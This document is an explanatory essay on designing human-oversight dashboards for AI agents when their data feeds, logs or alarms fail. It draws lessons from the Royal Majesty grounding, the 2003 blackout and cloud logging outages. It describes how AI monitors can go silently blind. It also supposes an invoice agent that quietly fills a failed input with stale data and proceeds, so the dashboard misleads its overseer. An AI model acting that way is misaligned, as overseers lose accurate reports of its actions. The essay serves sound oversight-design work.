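# Designing human oversight displays for AI systems when data feeds fail

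## What overseers see, and how information gets lost

An office worker supervises six AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The agents are fixing bugs, updating a customer database and paying invoices. The worker's dashboard has a tile for each agent, showing its current step, the money it has spent and its error count. At ten past two the feed from the invoice agent stops. The agent may have crashed or finished, or it may still be paying invoices. Its tile reads "checking invoice 214", as it did a minute ago.

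People who supervise AI systems rarely see the system's actions directly. They usually rely on dashboards, logs, alarms, video and the AI's own account of what it has done, all of which depend on sensors, software and networks that can fail. Operators of ships, aircraft, power grids and nuclear plants faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, so most of what engineers know about designing displays for it comes from those industries.

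### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them, so a bystander who happens to notice something doesn't count. Oversight works if it makes harms less likely or less severe. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives a similar definition. It adds that operators can deal with unforeseen situations only if they have enough time to react and an interface that helps.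 The EU's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems.

Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for monitoring: the relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Cues are less available when they are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and an action that is feasible at that moment.

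*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work and similarly separates "epistemic access", enough knowledge to recognise a risk, from "causal power", the means to do something about it. When a feed fails, overseers lose epistemic access but may keep causal power. The office worker can still press "stop" on the invoice agent, but no longer has the information to decide whether to.

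### The path from the system to the person

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and checks the design of their control rooms. Its *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes how a reading gets from the plant to the operator. A sensor takes a measurement, processing equipment converts it, software compares it or combines it with other readings, and a display shows the result. Communication links connect these steps. An AI agent's dashboard has much the same chain, but the sensor is replaced by the code that writes the agent's trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool uses and results. The NRC's research did not cover AI agents, so the parallels below are analogies, though fairly close ones.

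Information can be lost or distorted at the source. A sensor can fail completely, drift slowly from the true value or stick at one reading. Logging code can crash, or it can work as written and still miss things. If an agent writes and runs a script that takes a hundred separate actions, the trace may contain only one line, "ran script".

During transmission, a link can fail or deliver messages late. The NRC cites a 2009 finding by Kisner and colleagues that a degraded communication link can deprive the operator of the same information as a failed sensor would. The two can look identical to the overseer, but a working agent on a failed link requires a different response from a failed agent.

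Software processes the raw record before it reaches the screen, filtering, averaging and adding up data and setting off alarms. On an agent dashboard, this stage may include a monitor, a program (often itself an AI model) that reads the trace and flags problems to people. A fault at this stage can leave the original data intact but spoil everything the software builds from it. Self-checks are of limited help because they may detect only the failures their designers had in mind.

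The display can freeze, or keep showing an old value when no new one arrives. Stale data is an old value that the screen still shows as current. A silent failure occurs when an alarm or a channel (one path by which information reaches the overseer) disappears and the display gives no sign of it.

The NRC separates an operator's primary tasks, such as watching the plant and diagnosing faults, from the secondary work of finding and arranging information on screens. A corrupted display adds to the secondary work because the operator has to search other screens, at a time when the primary tasks probably need more attention than usual.

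### Five kinds of loss

What arrives at the end of this chain can be defective in five ways. On the office worker's dashboard they might look like this:

- Missing: the invoice agent's tile goes blank.
- Stale: the tile still reads "checking invoice 214" twenty minutes after the last message came in.
- Noisy: the estimate of how much work remains jumps between 30% and 70% with every update.
- Wrong but plausible: the error count reads 0 because the counting code does not recognise a new type of error message.
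- Derived from a failed source: the total spending of all six agents looks normal, but the software adds it up from six logs and one of them has stopped.

Degraded information is incomplete, late, noisy or of uncertain accuracy, but it may still support some decisions. For example, a noisy progress estimate is good enough to show that an agent is neither finished nor just starting.

These kinds of failure overlap somewhat, but some are much easier to notice than others. A blank tile is conspicuous, and noise is visible as erratic jumps. Stale data can be very convincing, but people can detect it if the designer provides a timestamp and they read it. A wrong but plausible value is harder to detect because it stays within the normal range and may even change from time to time, so people can catch it only by comparing it with something else. The NRC similarly notes that control room operators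 easily recognise a complete failure, while subtler degradations are hard to discern and still affect what operators do.

One of the NRC's examples shows how such a fault can go unnoticed for a long time. Operators watch the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls pressure in a reactor's cooling system. If the level sensor sticks at a normal reading, the operator's picture of the plant is correct as long as the true level is normal, so there is nothing to notice. The picture becomes wrong when the level falls, which is when the operator needs the sensor. Similarly, an error count stuck at 0 is harmless until the agent makes an error.

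Values that come from the same failed source also agree with each other. Some values on a display are sensed directly, while others are derived from other sensors' readings. If software calculates the flow into a tank from changes in the tank's level, a drifting level sensor produces a false level and a false inflow that matches it. An operator who sensibly checks one against the other will find them consistent. The number of readings on a screen can therefore be a poor guide to how much independent evidence there is.

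### What the overseer needs to know

Situation awareness means knowing what the supervised system is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. In the NRC's account, operators use a mental model of how the plant works, built from training and experience, to interpret readings and form a picture of the current situation. That picture can be wrong because of errors in the model or the readings. Even a well-trained operator who reasons correctly will misjudge the situation if the readings are false.

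Operators do more damage when they misunderstand a situation than when they press the wrong button by mistake. An operator who understands the situation but presses the wrong button has a good chance of noticing, because the plant does not respond as expected. But someone who misunderstands the situation can take a series of wrong actions that all fit the misunderstanding. In simulator experiments from 1991 that the NRC cites, 70% of reactor crews' errors were errors in assessing the situation. The share could be quite different today for people who supervise software agents, but a misunderstanding can lead them into a series of errors in the same way.

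### Redundancy and its limits

The standard defence against a lost channel is redundancy, which means sending the same information through more than one channel. The office worker might have both the invoice agent's trace and a list of payments from the bank. If the trace stops, the worker can still check the bank's list to see whether money is moving.

Redundancy protects against faults that affect one channel at a time. In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several channels. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that share a single connection to the process. When solids plug the connection, neither sensor detects high pressure. Rausand separates the root cause, which explains why an item failed (the solids), from the coupling factor, which explains why several did (the shared connection). Looking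 for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. The failures need not happen together. Humidity in a room full of gas detectors makes every detector more likely to fail, but they may fail at very different times, and each failure may look like an isolated fault.

The remedy is diversity, which means using redundant channels that work in different ways, so that one fault is unlikely to stop them all. In a lecture at the Politecnico di Milano, Zio (2025) distinguishes diversity of equipment (how it is made) from diversity of function (the physical principle by which it operates). Two servers running the same logging code are redundant but hardly diverse, because a bug in the code will affect both. The agent's trace and the bank's list are much more diverse.

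If two channels are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be out 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001), or about 53 minutes a year.

The beta-factor model drops the assumption of independence. It splits the failures of each channel into those that affect it alone and those that hit both, and β is the shared fraction. Let Q be the probability that any one channel is out. Both are out if a shared failure has happened, with probability βQ, or if two separate failures overlap, with probability (1 − β)Q × (1 − β)Q. To a close approximation:

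P(both out) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.01 and a tenth of failures shared, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 0.11% of the time. That is roughly eleven times as often as the independent figure, and nine and a half hours a year. (The model is normally about rates of failure. Using it for time out of service assumes that shared failures take as long to repair as the others.) Nearly all of the total comes from the βQ term, so the answer depends heavily on β:

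| Share of failures in common (β) | Both channels out | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010% | 53 minutes |
| 1% | 0.020% | 1.7 hours |
| 5% | 0.059% | 5.2 hours |
| 10% | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| 20% | 0.206% | 18 hours |
| 50% | 0.503% | 44 hours |

The βQ term also sets a lower limit on the time without any channel. With β at 10%, adding a third identical channel reduces that time only from 0.108% to 0.100%, while keeping two channels and halving β reduces it to 0.059%. Jones, a NASA engineer, explains in *High Reliability at Minimum Cost* that if shared causes account for a tenth of a unit's failure probability, no amount of redundancy can reduce the system's failure probability below that tenth. He suggests that testing and long experience can remove most of these shared-cause failures, but that they may still account for up to a tenth of the failure probability in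 new designs. In *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) gives one tenth as the typical share and concludes that having more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

Other estimates are similar. According to Rausand, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, yields values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), a paper on systems whose parts fail together, gives the same range for well-designed redundant equipment, and uses 20% for a "poorly separated" system and 50% for a "stressed" one. These figures are for industrial hardware. Feeds from AI agents often run through one logging library, on one cloud provider, maintained by one team, so they share many of the similarities Rausand lists. For a dashboard that relies on such feeds, 10% is probably too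 low.

Where a second channel is too expensive or impossible, designers can use analytical redundancy, which means checking a measured value against one calculated from other measurements. In a reactor, the physics of heat transfer links power, coolant flow and the rise in coolant temperature across the core, so any one of them can be calculated from the other two. If the flow meter's reading differs from the calculated flow, something is wrong. For an AI agent, one could multiply the number of its model calls by their average price and compare the result with the bill. The check needs a good model of the system and inputs that do not come from the suspect channel. It can also be inconclusive, which is one reason control-room displays carry data-quality labels showing whether a value is valid, invalid or not currently checkable.

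### Three design choices

Some information will still be lost despite all of this, so the designer has to decide in advance what the overseer will see and do when that happens. Accidents at sea, in the air, on the power grid and on city streets have tested three of these decisions.

Designers must decide whether to hide, flag or estimate a lost value. Hiding it prevents the overseer from acting on a false value but leaves a gap in the display. Flagging it keeps the last known value and adds a warning, which works if people notice the warning. Estimating it fills the gap, but the estimate is easy to mistake for a measurement. The NRC also asks designers whether operators should stop using the display altogether once they detect a failure.

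Another design choice is whether to provide one display or several. A single display that combines many readings saves the overseer from searching and can reveal patterns that separate gauges do not, but one bad input can distort the whole display. Several displays let the overseer compare readings but add to the secondary work, and they offer little protection if they all draw on the same feed. Industry guidance that the NRC reviews therefore calls for backup equipment that is not vulnerable to the same failures as the equipment it replaces.

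The last question is whether the supervised system should carry on or stop when the overseer cannot see. For a reactor, the same guidance lists shutting down at once, or holding the current state for a set period while the crew watches for reasons to shut down. Many systems have a fallback mode, a reduced way of operating that they enter when they lose some of their inputs. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. For the invoice agent, stopping may well be the cautious choice, though a pause halfway through a payment could leave the accounts inconsistent.

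## A ship that sailed on an estimated position: the Royal Majesty, 1995

On the evening of 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles (19 km) east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought they were in the shipping lanes 17 nautical miles (31 km) further east. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

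The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a loose antenna cable. The rest of the navigation equipment worked, but for more than a day the displays showed an estimated position as if it were a measured one.

### The loose cable

The ship's GPS receiver got its satellite signals through an antenna on the roof of the bridge. The antenna cable lay unsecured across the roof, where people could trip over it. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June, the signal dropped out. It returned briefly, but by 13:12 it was gone for good. The NTSB could time the loss precisely because a logging machine on the bridge took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. From then on, the log alternated between courses of 197° and 0°, while the ship was actually heading 336°. The machine stood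 against the rear wall of the bridge, so the crew had evidence of the fault nearby for the rest of the voyage.

Without satellites, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, an old method of estimating a ship's position from its speed and heading:

estimated position = last known position + (speed × time, in the direction of the heading)

A ship that heads 336° at 14 knots for an hour should end up 12.8 miles further north and 5.7 miles further west. The calculation leaves out any sideways push from wind and current. Each estimate starts from the one before, so the errors add up until someone measures the position again.

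The wind blew steadily from the east-northeast and pushed the ship towards the coast. The error grew to 17 miles in the 33.2 hours between the loss of the signal and the grounding at 22:25 the next day, an average drift of 17 / 33.2 = 0.51 miles per hour. The NTSB estimates that the current raised by the wind could account for about 0.32 miles per hour of this. The wind also pushed on the ship's high sides. The autopilot would normally have compared the ship's position with the planned route and steered slightly into the wind to compensate, but the estimated position did not include the drift, so the autopilot did not correct for it.

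### What the bridge showed

The receiver was designed to signal the switch in four ways:

- Sound: it gave a series of chirps, like those of a wristwatch alarm, that lasted one second in total. The receiver was behind a partition, about 15 feet from the console where the officer on watch worked.
- Text: the letters "SOL" (for "solution", meaning that the satellite position was invalid) and "DR" (dead reckoning) stayed on its small screen until after the grounding. They were about a sixth of the size of the position digits, which kept updating in the same format as before.
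- External alarm: a switch closed that could have set off a loud alarm elsewhere on the bridge, but the installer had not connected one.
- Data: a marker in the messages to the autopilot changed from "valid" to "invalid". The autopilot's software did not check this marker.

The autopilot ignored the marker because its maker, STN Atlas, and the receiver's maker, Raytheon, had made different assumptions. Both used an industry format for messages between marine devices. The format had no standard way to indicate that a GPS receiver was using dead reckoning, so Raytheon kept the usual GPS identifier and changed only the validity marker. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank positions, stop sending or repeat the same position. Blank or missing data would have made the autopilot switch to its own dead reckoning and highlight the change on every navigation and radar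 display. This fallback never started because the receiver was already supplying plausible positions from its own, poorly announced dead reckoning.

The failure would have been easier to catch if the receiver had also lost its speed and heading inputs. In the NTSB's tests, a receiver without those inputs or satellite signals sent a frozen position, which STN Atlas said would have triggered an alarm.

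The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning estimate and was designed to sound an alarm if the two differed by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed log, so the two estimates drifted together. At the average rate of drift, the true error passed 200 metres after about 13 minutes. By the end it was more than 150 times that limit, and the alarm had not sounded. Analytical redundancy fails in this way when the measured and calculated values come from the same inputs.

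The NTSB thinks a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers ask how each part can fail and what would follow, would probably have exposed these problems. The analysis needs repeating when someone replaces a component, because the ship's receiver and autopilot each behaved as designed and the fault lay in the combination.

### Other channels on the bridge

The crew had several ways to find the ship's position without GPS, including Loran-C, which uses radio transmitters on land. The Loran-C receiver was next to the GPS unit, and after the grounding it showed the correct position. Near Bermuda the two systems normally differed by up to a mile, which would have hidden the drift for the first two hours or so. Near the US coast the officers expected them to agree within about 500 metres, and by late afternoon on 10 June the actual difference was about 14 miles. The chief officer testified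 that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of only a mile. That is unlikely if the Loran-C was working, and the NTSB concluded that the crew was not deliberately cross-checking.

The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The chart, the console map and the receiver matched because they all showed the same estimate.

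Radar measures the distance to real objects, so the GPS fault did not affect it. The console laid a map of the route and its buoys over the radar picture, using the GPS position to place the map. A mismatch between the mapped buoys and their radar echoes should have exposed the error. But at about 18:45, an echo appeared just where the map showed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. It probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles west-southwest of the entrance, and the ship was about 15 miles off course in the same direction. Glare from the setting sun kept the chief officer from identifying the buoy by eye, and he told the captain that they had passed the entrance buoy.

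The second officer, who had taken over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had. He later explained that he had checked the GPS and it showed the ship on track. He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen. The lookouts said they reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, which were on the island, and finally blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged each report but took no action. A fishing boat tried to radio the ship at 20:42, but its calls did not sound urgent and no one answered.

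The depth sounder could have alerted the crew to the error. They normally set its alarm to sound when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but the alarm was still set to 0, the setting for harbours. The NTSB estimates that the correct setting might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning. The crew could also have checked the depth on the console by pressing a button.

### Negligence or design

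The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's inaction. Later writers have criticised this conclusion for opposite reasons.

Jim Austin, a former US Navy navigator, argues in Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* that the NTSB concentrated on automation and neglected basic seamanship. He sees the overriding cause as the failure to use all the available information. Setting the radar to a longer range, checking the depth or plotting a Loran-C position would each have alerted the watch, and all three were routine practice near a dangerous coast.

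Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, think that the NTSB relied too much on human shortcomings to explain the accident. They reconstruct the voyage from the crew's side and ask why each action made sense at the time. They distinguish available data from observable data, whose meaning people can extract in the course of their work. The letters "DR" were available on the GPS screen for 33 hours, but an officer who went to the chart table was looking for coordinates, and the coordinates looked normal.

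The crew had also learned from experience to expect visible signs of a lost signal. Until the cruise line moved the antenna in February 1995, parts of the ship sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The console map then jumped around and the 200-metre alarm usually sounded. Lützhöft and Dekker think this led the crew to believe that "a stable map is a good map". When the cable came loose, the map stayed stable. The NTSB similarly suggests that the officers had come to rely on the backup alarm and no longer checked the receiver's status.

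Austin's account fits the last two hours better. The second officer reported a buoy he hadn't seen, which was not the result of any display, and the lookouts told him plainly what was outside. The officers can fairly be criticized for neglecting Loran-C throughout the voyage, although the company's written instructions did not require them to compare it with GPS.

Negligence is a weak explanation for the missed "DR". All three watch officers knew what the letters meant, had seen them before, and read coordinates from that screen watch after watch, yet neither they nor the master noticed the letters until the ship was aground. If several experienced people miss the same sign, a more diligent crew might well miss it too. The officers' training gave them little help because it took place on the job in routine conditions, where they probably saw few malfunctions.

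### Showing an estimate as an estimate

After the accident, the cruise line fitted a different GPS receiver, which cannot do dead reckoning. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), an urgent letter to the marine electronics association, explains that this receiver sends blank positions when it loses the satellite signal, which should set off the autopilot's alarm immediately. Hiding the position is much safer than showing an unmarked estimate, but it discards useful information. Half an hour after the cable failed, the estimate was off by only about a quarter of a mile, which is accurate enough for the open ocean.

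An estimate is useful if people can see where it comes from, how old the last measurement is and how large the error may have become. The console could have shown something like "Estimated position. Last satellite fix 29 hours ago. Possible error 29 miles." The map could have shown the ship as a circle whose radius was the assumed drift per hour multiplied by the hours since the last fix. The designer can't know the drift in advance and has to choose a cautious value, say one mile per hour. At that rate, the circle would have had a radius of nearly 30 miles by the time the chief officer saw the buoy on the radar, and it would have covered both the shipping lanes and the shoals. It would have been obvious that he couldn't identify the buoy from the map.

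This information has to be where people make decisions. On the Royal Majesty, that was the console, where nothing visibly changed when the receiver switched modes. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and systems that automatically compare independent position receivers. Lützhöft and Dekker add that a message announcing the mode is not enough. They want displays that highlight changes, help people anticipate what will happen next and form patterns people can take in at a glance. A growing circle would do most of this, but neither the NTSB nor Lützhöft and Dekker report a trial of one, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real bridge.

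An AI agent that fills in a missing input and continues could cause the same problem. Suppose the invoice agent needs today's exchange rate and the currency service does not respond. It uses last month's rate and pays the invoice. The trace contains the failed request, just as the GPS messages contained the "invalid" marker, but the dashboard shows only "invoice 214 paid" and an amount. A monitor that recalculates the payment with the rate in the trace will find no error, for the same reason that the 200-metre alarm did not sound.

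Labels for source and age should carry over to AI systems fairly easily. The software that supplies the exchange rate can attach a time and a data-quality label, and the dashboard can treat any unlabeled value as unvalidated. This avoids STN Atlas's mistake of assuming that a failed source will look broken.

The size of the error is harder to show. Designers can roughly estimate how far a ship could have drifted because winds and currents have limits. An exchange rate also tends to move gradually, so it may be reasonable to estimate its maximum error from its age. But if a language model makes up a supplier's account number, the number can be completely wrong from the start, and its age can't be used to estimate the error. For inputs like this, the agent should leave the field blank and stop to ask.

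## Alarms that stopped without warning: the 2003 North American blackout and later logging failures

The Royal Majesty's display showed the officers a wrong position, but small letters next to it marked it as an estimate. When an alarm system fails, operators may have nothing to notice, because a screen without alarms is also what they see on a quiet day. The alarms failed this way at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. Its control room worked without them for almost an hour and a half before anyone there raised the problem, while one power line after another failed around Cleveland. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

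### The afternoon at FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy's operators ran their grid through an energy management system, software that collects readings from substations, displays them and lets operators control equipment remotely. No one can watch all the readings at once, so the system raises an alarm when a power line disconnects ("trips") or a reading passes a limit. The timeline below comes from *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the joint government investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

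| Time | Events | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls. | Nothing. The last valid alarm has just come in. |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects by itself. | At 14:32 AEP, a neighbouring utility, phones to ask about it. They have no alarm or log entry. |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over. | Nothing. |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too. | Nothing, although their screens probably slow down. |
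| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips. | Nothing. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server. The alarms stay dead. | Nothing. |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips. | Over the next few minutes, power plants and other control centres phone about disturbances. |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good. | At 15:42 one operator tells the IT staff that the system has stopped updating. |
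| 16:05 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips and the blackout starts to spread. | They know the grid is in trouble, but they have not declared an emergency. |

According to FirstEnergy's later analysis, the alarm program got stuck on one alarm without crashing, and new data piled up until they overflowed the program's memory. Most of the system kept working, collecting valid readings and sending them to neighbouring control centres, so FirstEnergy's operators could still see the true state of the grid on their own screens if they opened the right page. If they had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the pages by hand, though this would have been slow and they would have had to guess which pages mattered.

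FirstEnergy kept a backup server ready in case another failed. When the main server went down, its programs moved to the backup automatically, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. This was a common-cause failure because the transfer had copied the fault from one server to the other.

With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. At that speed, reaching a page three levels down in the menus would take about three minutes. Pens in the control room also plotted the total load and the flow on important lines on moving strips of paper. The paper kept scrolling, but the pens stayed at the last valid reading and drew straight lines. The Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed or reported this, although someone mentioned "flatlining" in a recorded conversation at 15:01.

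The IT staff knew more than the operators did. The system automatically paged the staff when some remote terminals failed and again when each server failed, but the staff did not tell the control room. After the restart at 15:08, a diagnostic check confirmed that the computer and all the expected programs were running, but the alarm program was still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether they were getting alarms again.

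People outside FirstEnergy noticed signs of trouble that its operators had missed. AEP owned the other end of the Star–South Canton line, and its equipment had recorded the trip. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation, FirstEnergy's operator answered that he'd had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP dismissed its own evidence as a fluke. At 15:35 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant reported a spike on the plant's main transformer and said he knew something "ain't right". FirstEnergy's staff now suspected a fault, but they thought it was on local distribution lines or someone else's grid. A tree-trimming crew that had seen the Hanna–Juniper line hit a tree also misled them by naming a different line, which the operator's screen showed to be carrying power.

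MISO, the region's grid reliability coordinator, was receiving FirstEnergy's data and might have caught the error. But its alarms named circuit breakers, so its staff had to look up which line a breaker belonged to. Its model of the grid had also stopped giving usable results because it still included a line in another company's area that had tripped at 14:02. MISO corrected the model by hand and got a valid result only at 15:41.

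The delay mattered because the only remedy likely to work was to cut off some customers deliberately, and the cut needed kept growing. The Task Force's modelling suggests that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have saved the Sammis–Star line. By 16:05 it would have taken 1,500 megawatts. FirstEnergy could switch off few customers remotely, so it would have had to send people out to disconnect most of them. With working alarms, the operators would have learned of the first lost line an hour before the blackout spread, but they had only 24 minutes.

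A software bug caused the alarm failure, and the vendor, General Electric, later supplied fixes, according to CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*. But the industry's reliability council, NERC, warned against naming the bug as the cause of the blackout. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The evidence supports this view. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one operator told investigators that he wasn't surprised they had failed again. Yet the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, and its control room had no wall map of the grid, which many others had.

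### Why silence looked like normality

An alarm system reports changes. If nothing arrives, either nothing has changed or the system is dead, and the screen is the same in both cases. How much a silence should worry an operator depends on how often the alarms normally sound. Suppose that a working system raises λ alarms an hour at random moments, and that the operator starts with a probability p that the system is dead. A working system stays silent for t hours with probability e^(−λt), and a dead one always does. By Bayes' rule, after t hours of silence:

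odds that the system is dead = p/(1 − p) × e^(λt)

Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the alarm system has failed when a silence begins. If alarms usually sound six times an hour, the probability of failure rises to 2% after half an hour of silence, 29% after an hour and 87% after 88 minutes, which is how long FirstEnergy's alarms were silent before an operator reported it. If alarms usually sound once an hour, the probability after 88 minutes is only 0.4%. An 88-minute silence is therefore strong evidence of failure only when alarms are usually frequent.

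These rates are made up, but 14 August was plainly a busy day. In the early afternoon, FirstEnergy's reliability operator was telling power plants that voltages were sagging across the whole system. Alarms should have been more frequent than usual, and an hour without any should have looked odd. However, this operator worked across the hall from those who watched the transmission lines. Operators kept separate handwritten logs and had no regular briefing for the incoming shift. One person knew that remote terminals had failed, another saw that the totals on a scheduling page were not updating, and others had taken AEP's call. Each sign could have meant only a minor fault, and no one put them together.

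FirstEnergy's operators also treated the lack of alarms as evidence against callers who reported trips. Their doubt was reasonable because they believed the alarms were working, but each time they checked a report against their own screens, they became more confident in a false picture of the grid.

### Frozen screens in nuclear and chemical plants

Nuclear control rooms have had similar failures in their annunciators, the panels of windows that light up when alarms go off. The NRC cites a case, from a 1996 review by Galletti, in which a computer-based annunciator locked up and the crew did not notice for over an hour. An operator discovered the failure when an alarm came through on an auxiliary printer but the matching window stayed dark. Investigators traced the fault to a particular keyboard entry, which could lock up the system when a switch was in the wrong position. The operators had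 no procedure for losing the annunciator, and their training didn't include routine checks that it was working.

The printer worked as a second alarm channel, but it could reveal the fault only when the next real alarm came in. It therefore could not alert the crew to the fault before something went wrong in the plant.

Displays of measured values can also freeze. When a processor stops or gets stuck in an endless calculation, the screen may keep showing a reading within the normal range. In March 2006, the emergency data display at the St. Lucie plant in Florida failed twice during a training exercise, leaving the consoles in its technical support centre essentially static. People expect values to move during an exercise, but a reactor running steadily at full power produces nearly constant readings, so a frozen screen could pass for a live one for much longer.

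A frozen display is more dangerous when operators are using it to control a process. The NRC retells a case, described by Lorenzo in 1990, in which a disturbance at a chemical plant produced so much data that the control system stopped updating its screens. The operators adjusted valves, saw no change in the readings, and kept adjusting until some valves were fully open and others fully closed. This worsened the disturbance and forced an emergency shutdown. Increasing an adjustment that seems to have no effect is a sensible response, but when the display is frozen, it pushes controls to their limits.

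Status lights can fail in the same way. In 2007 the Perry nuclear plant had a weak power supply in the controls for its feedwater pumps, but the status light showed the supply as normal. When a second supply failed, the weak one could not carry the load, so the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. The light presumably showed only that the supply was on, not that it could carry the load. FirstEnergy's diagnostic check had the same weakness when it confirmed that a frozen program was running.

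### Missing logs at Microsoft

Cloud companies record sign-ins and other events in logs, which security software searches for signs of an attack. From 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's logs were incomplete. In its own review, quoted by Help Net Security in *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*, Microsoft attributed the problem to a bug in its internal monitoring agents, which are ordinary programs that collect and upload logs, not AI agents. The bug appeared when Microsoft rolled out a fix for a different problem in its log collection service.

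Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September and about two weeks later introduced a partial workaround, periodically restarting the agents or their servers. The restarts made the logs more complete but delayed some of them, as Ferreira notes in *Multiple Services*. Some services kept losing logs until 3 October, according to CISO2CISO, and Microsoft could not recover all the lost logs.

The products customers used kept working, and most log entries probably still arrived, so a security team looking at its dashboard would have seen sign-ins scrolling past as usual. The affected products included Microsoft Sentinel, which scans logs and raises alerts, so a customer with no alerts could not tell whether there had been no attack or an attack had gone unrecorded. The listing on cloudscout.one, *Multiple Services* (2024), dates Microsoft's notice to 3 October, four weeks after the company detected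 the fault. Only global administrators and people with a special privacy role could open the notice, and many of the analysts who relied on the logs probably had neither role. At FirstEnergy, too, some people knew about the fault, but not those relying on the data.

### Blocked access at OpenAI

On 11 December 2024, a change intended to improve monitoring took down most of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, for more than four hours, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). The company runs its models on hundreds of computer clusters that use Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work, and a control plane, which manages the cluster. That afternoon, engineers rolled out a new telemetry service to collect measurements from the control plane. Its configuration made every computer in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the control plane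 at the same time. In the largest clusters, requests from thousands of computers overwhelmed the control plane, and it collapsed.

The engineers had tested the service a day earlier on a cluster that was too small to show the problem. Stale data then hid it during the rollout. Programs in a cluster look up each other's addresses in a directory (DNS) that depends on the control plane, but each computer keeps a temporary copy of recent addresses. After the control plane failed, services kept running on these copies, which expired over the next 20 minutes. By then the rollout had reached nearly every cluster.

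Unlike FirstEnergy's alarms, these worked. They went off at 3:13 pm, three minutes before customers noticed anything, and by 3:16 the engineers knew the cause. To fix it, they had to remove the telemetry service, but they could do that only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept their commands. They tried at the same time to shrink the clusters, block new requests and add capacity to the control plane. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

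OpenAI's engineers understood the fault 80 minutes before they could repair a single cluster. FirstEnergy's operators could still control much of their grid but did not know that they needed to act. Even a working display is of little use if the same fault disables the stop button. A similar problem occurred in 2006 at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where excess traffic on the data network knocked out the controls of the pumps that circulate water through a reactor. According to the NRC, the operators' displays did not show that the network was overloaded.

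### Heartbeats and test alarms

The simplest protection against a silent failure is a heartbeat, a small message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still working. The receiver raises an alarm when the messages stop. A heartbeat solves the problem in the Bayesian calculation above because its normal rate is high and known in advance, so even a short silence is evidence of a failure.

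The designer has to choose how often to send the message and how many can go missing before the alarm sounds. If a program sends one every 10 seconds and the receiver raises the alarm after three misses in a row, it will detect a failure within 20 to 30 seconds. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, three in a row go missing by chance one time in a million, which at 8,640 messages a day produces a false alarm roughly every four months. An alarm after two misses would be about ten seconds faster but would produce nearly one false alarm a day, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures.

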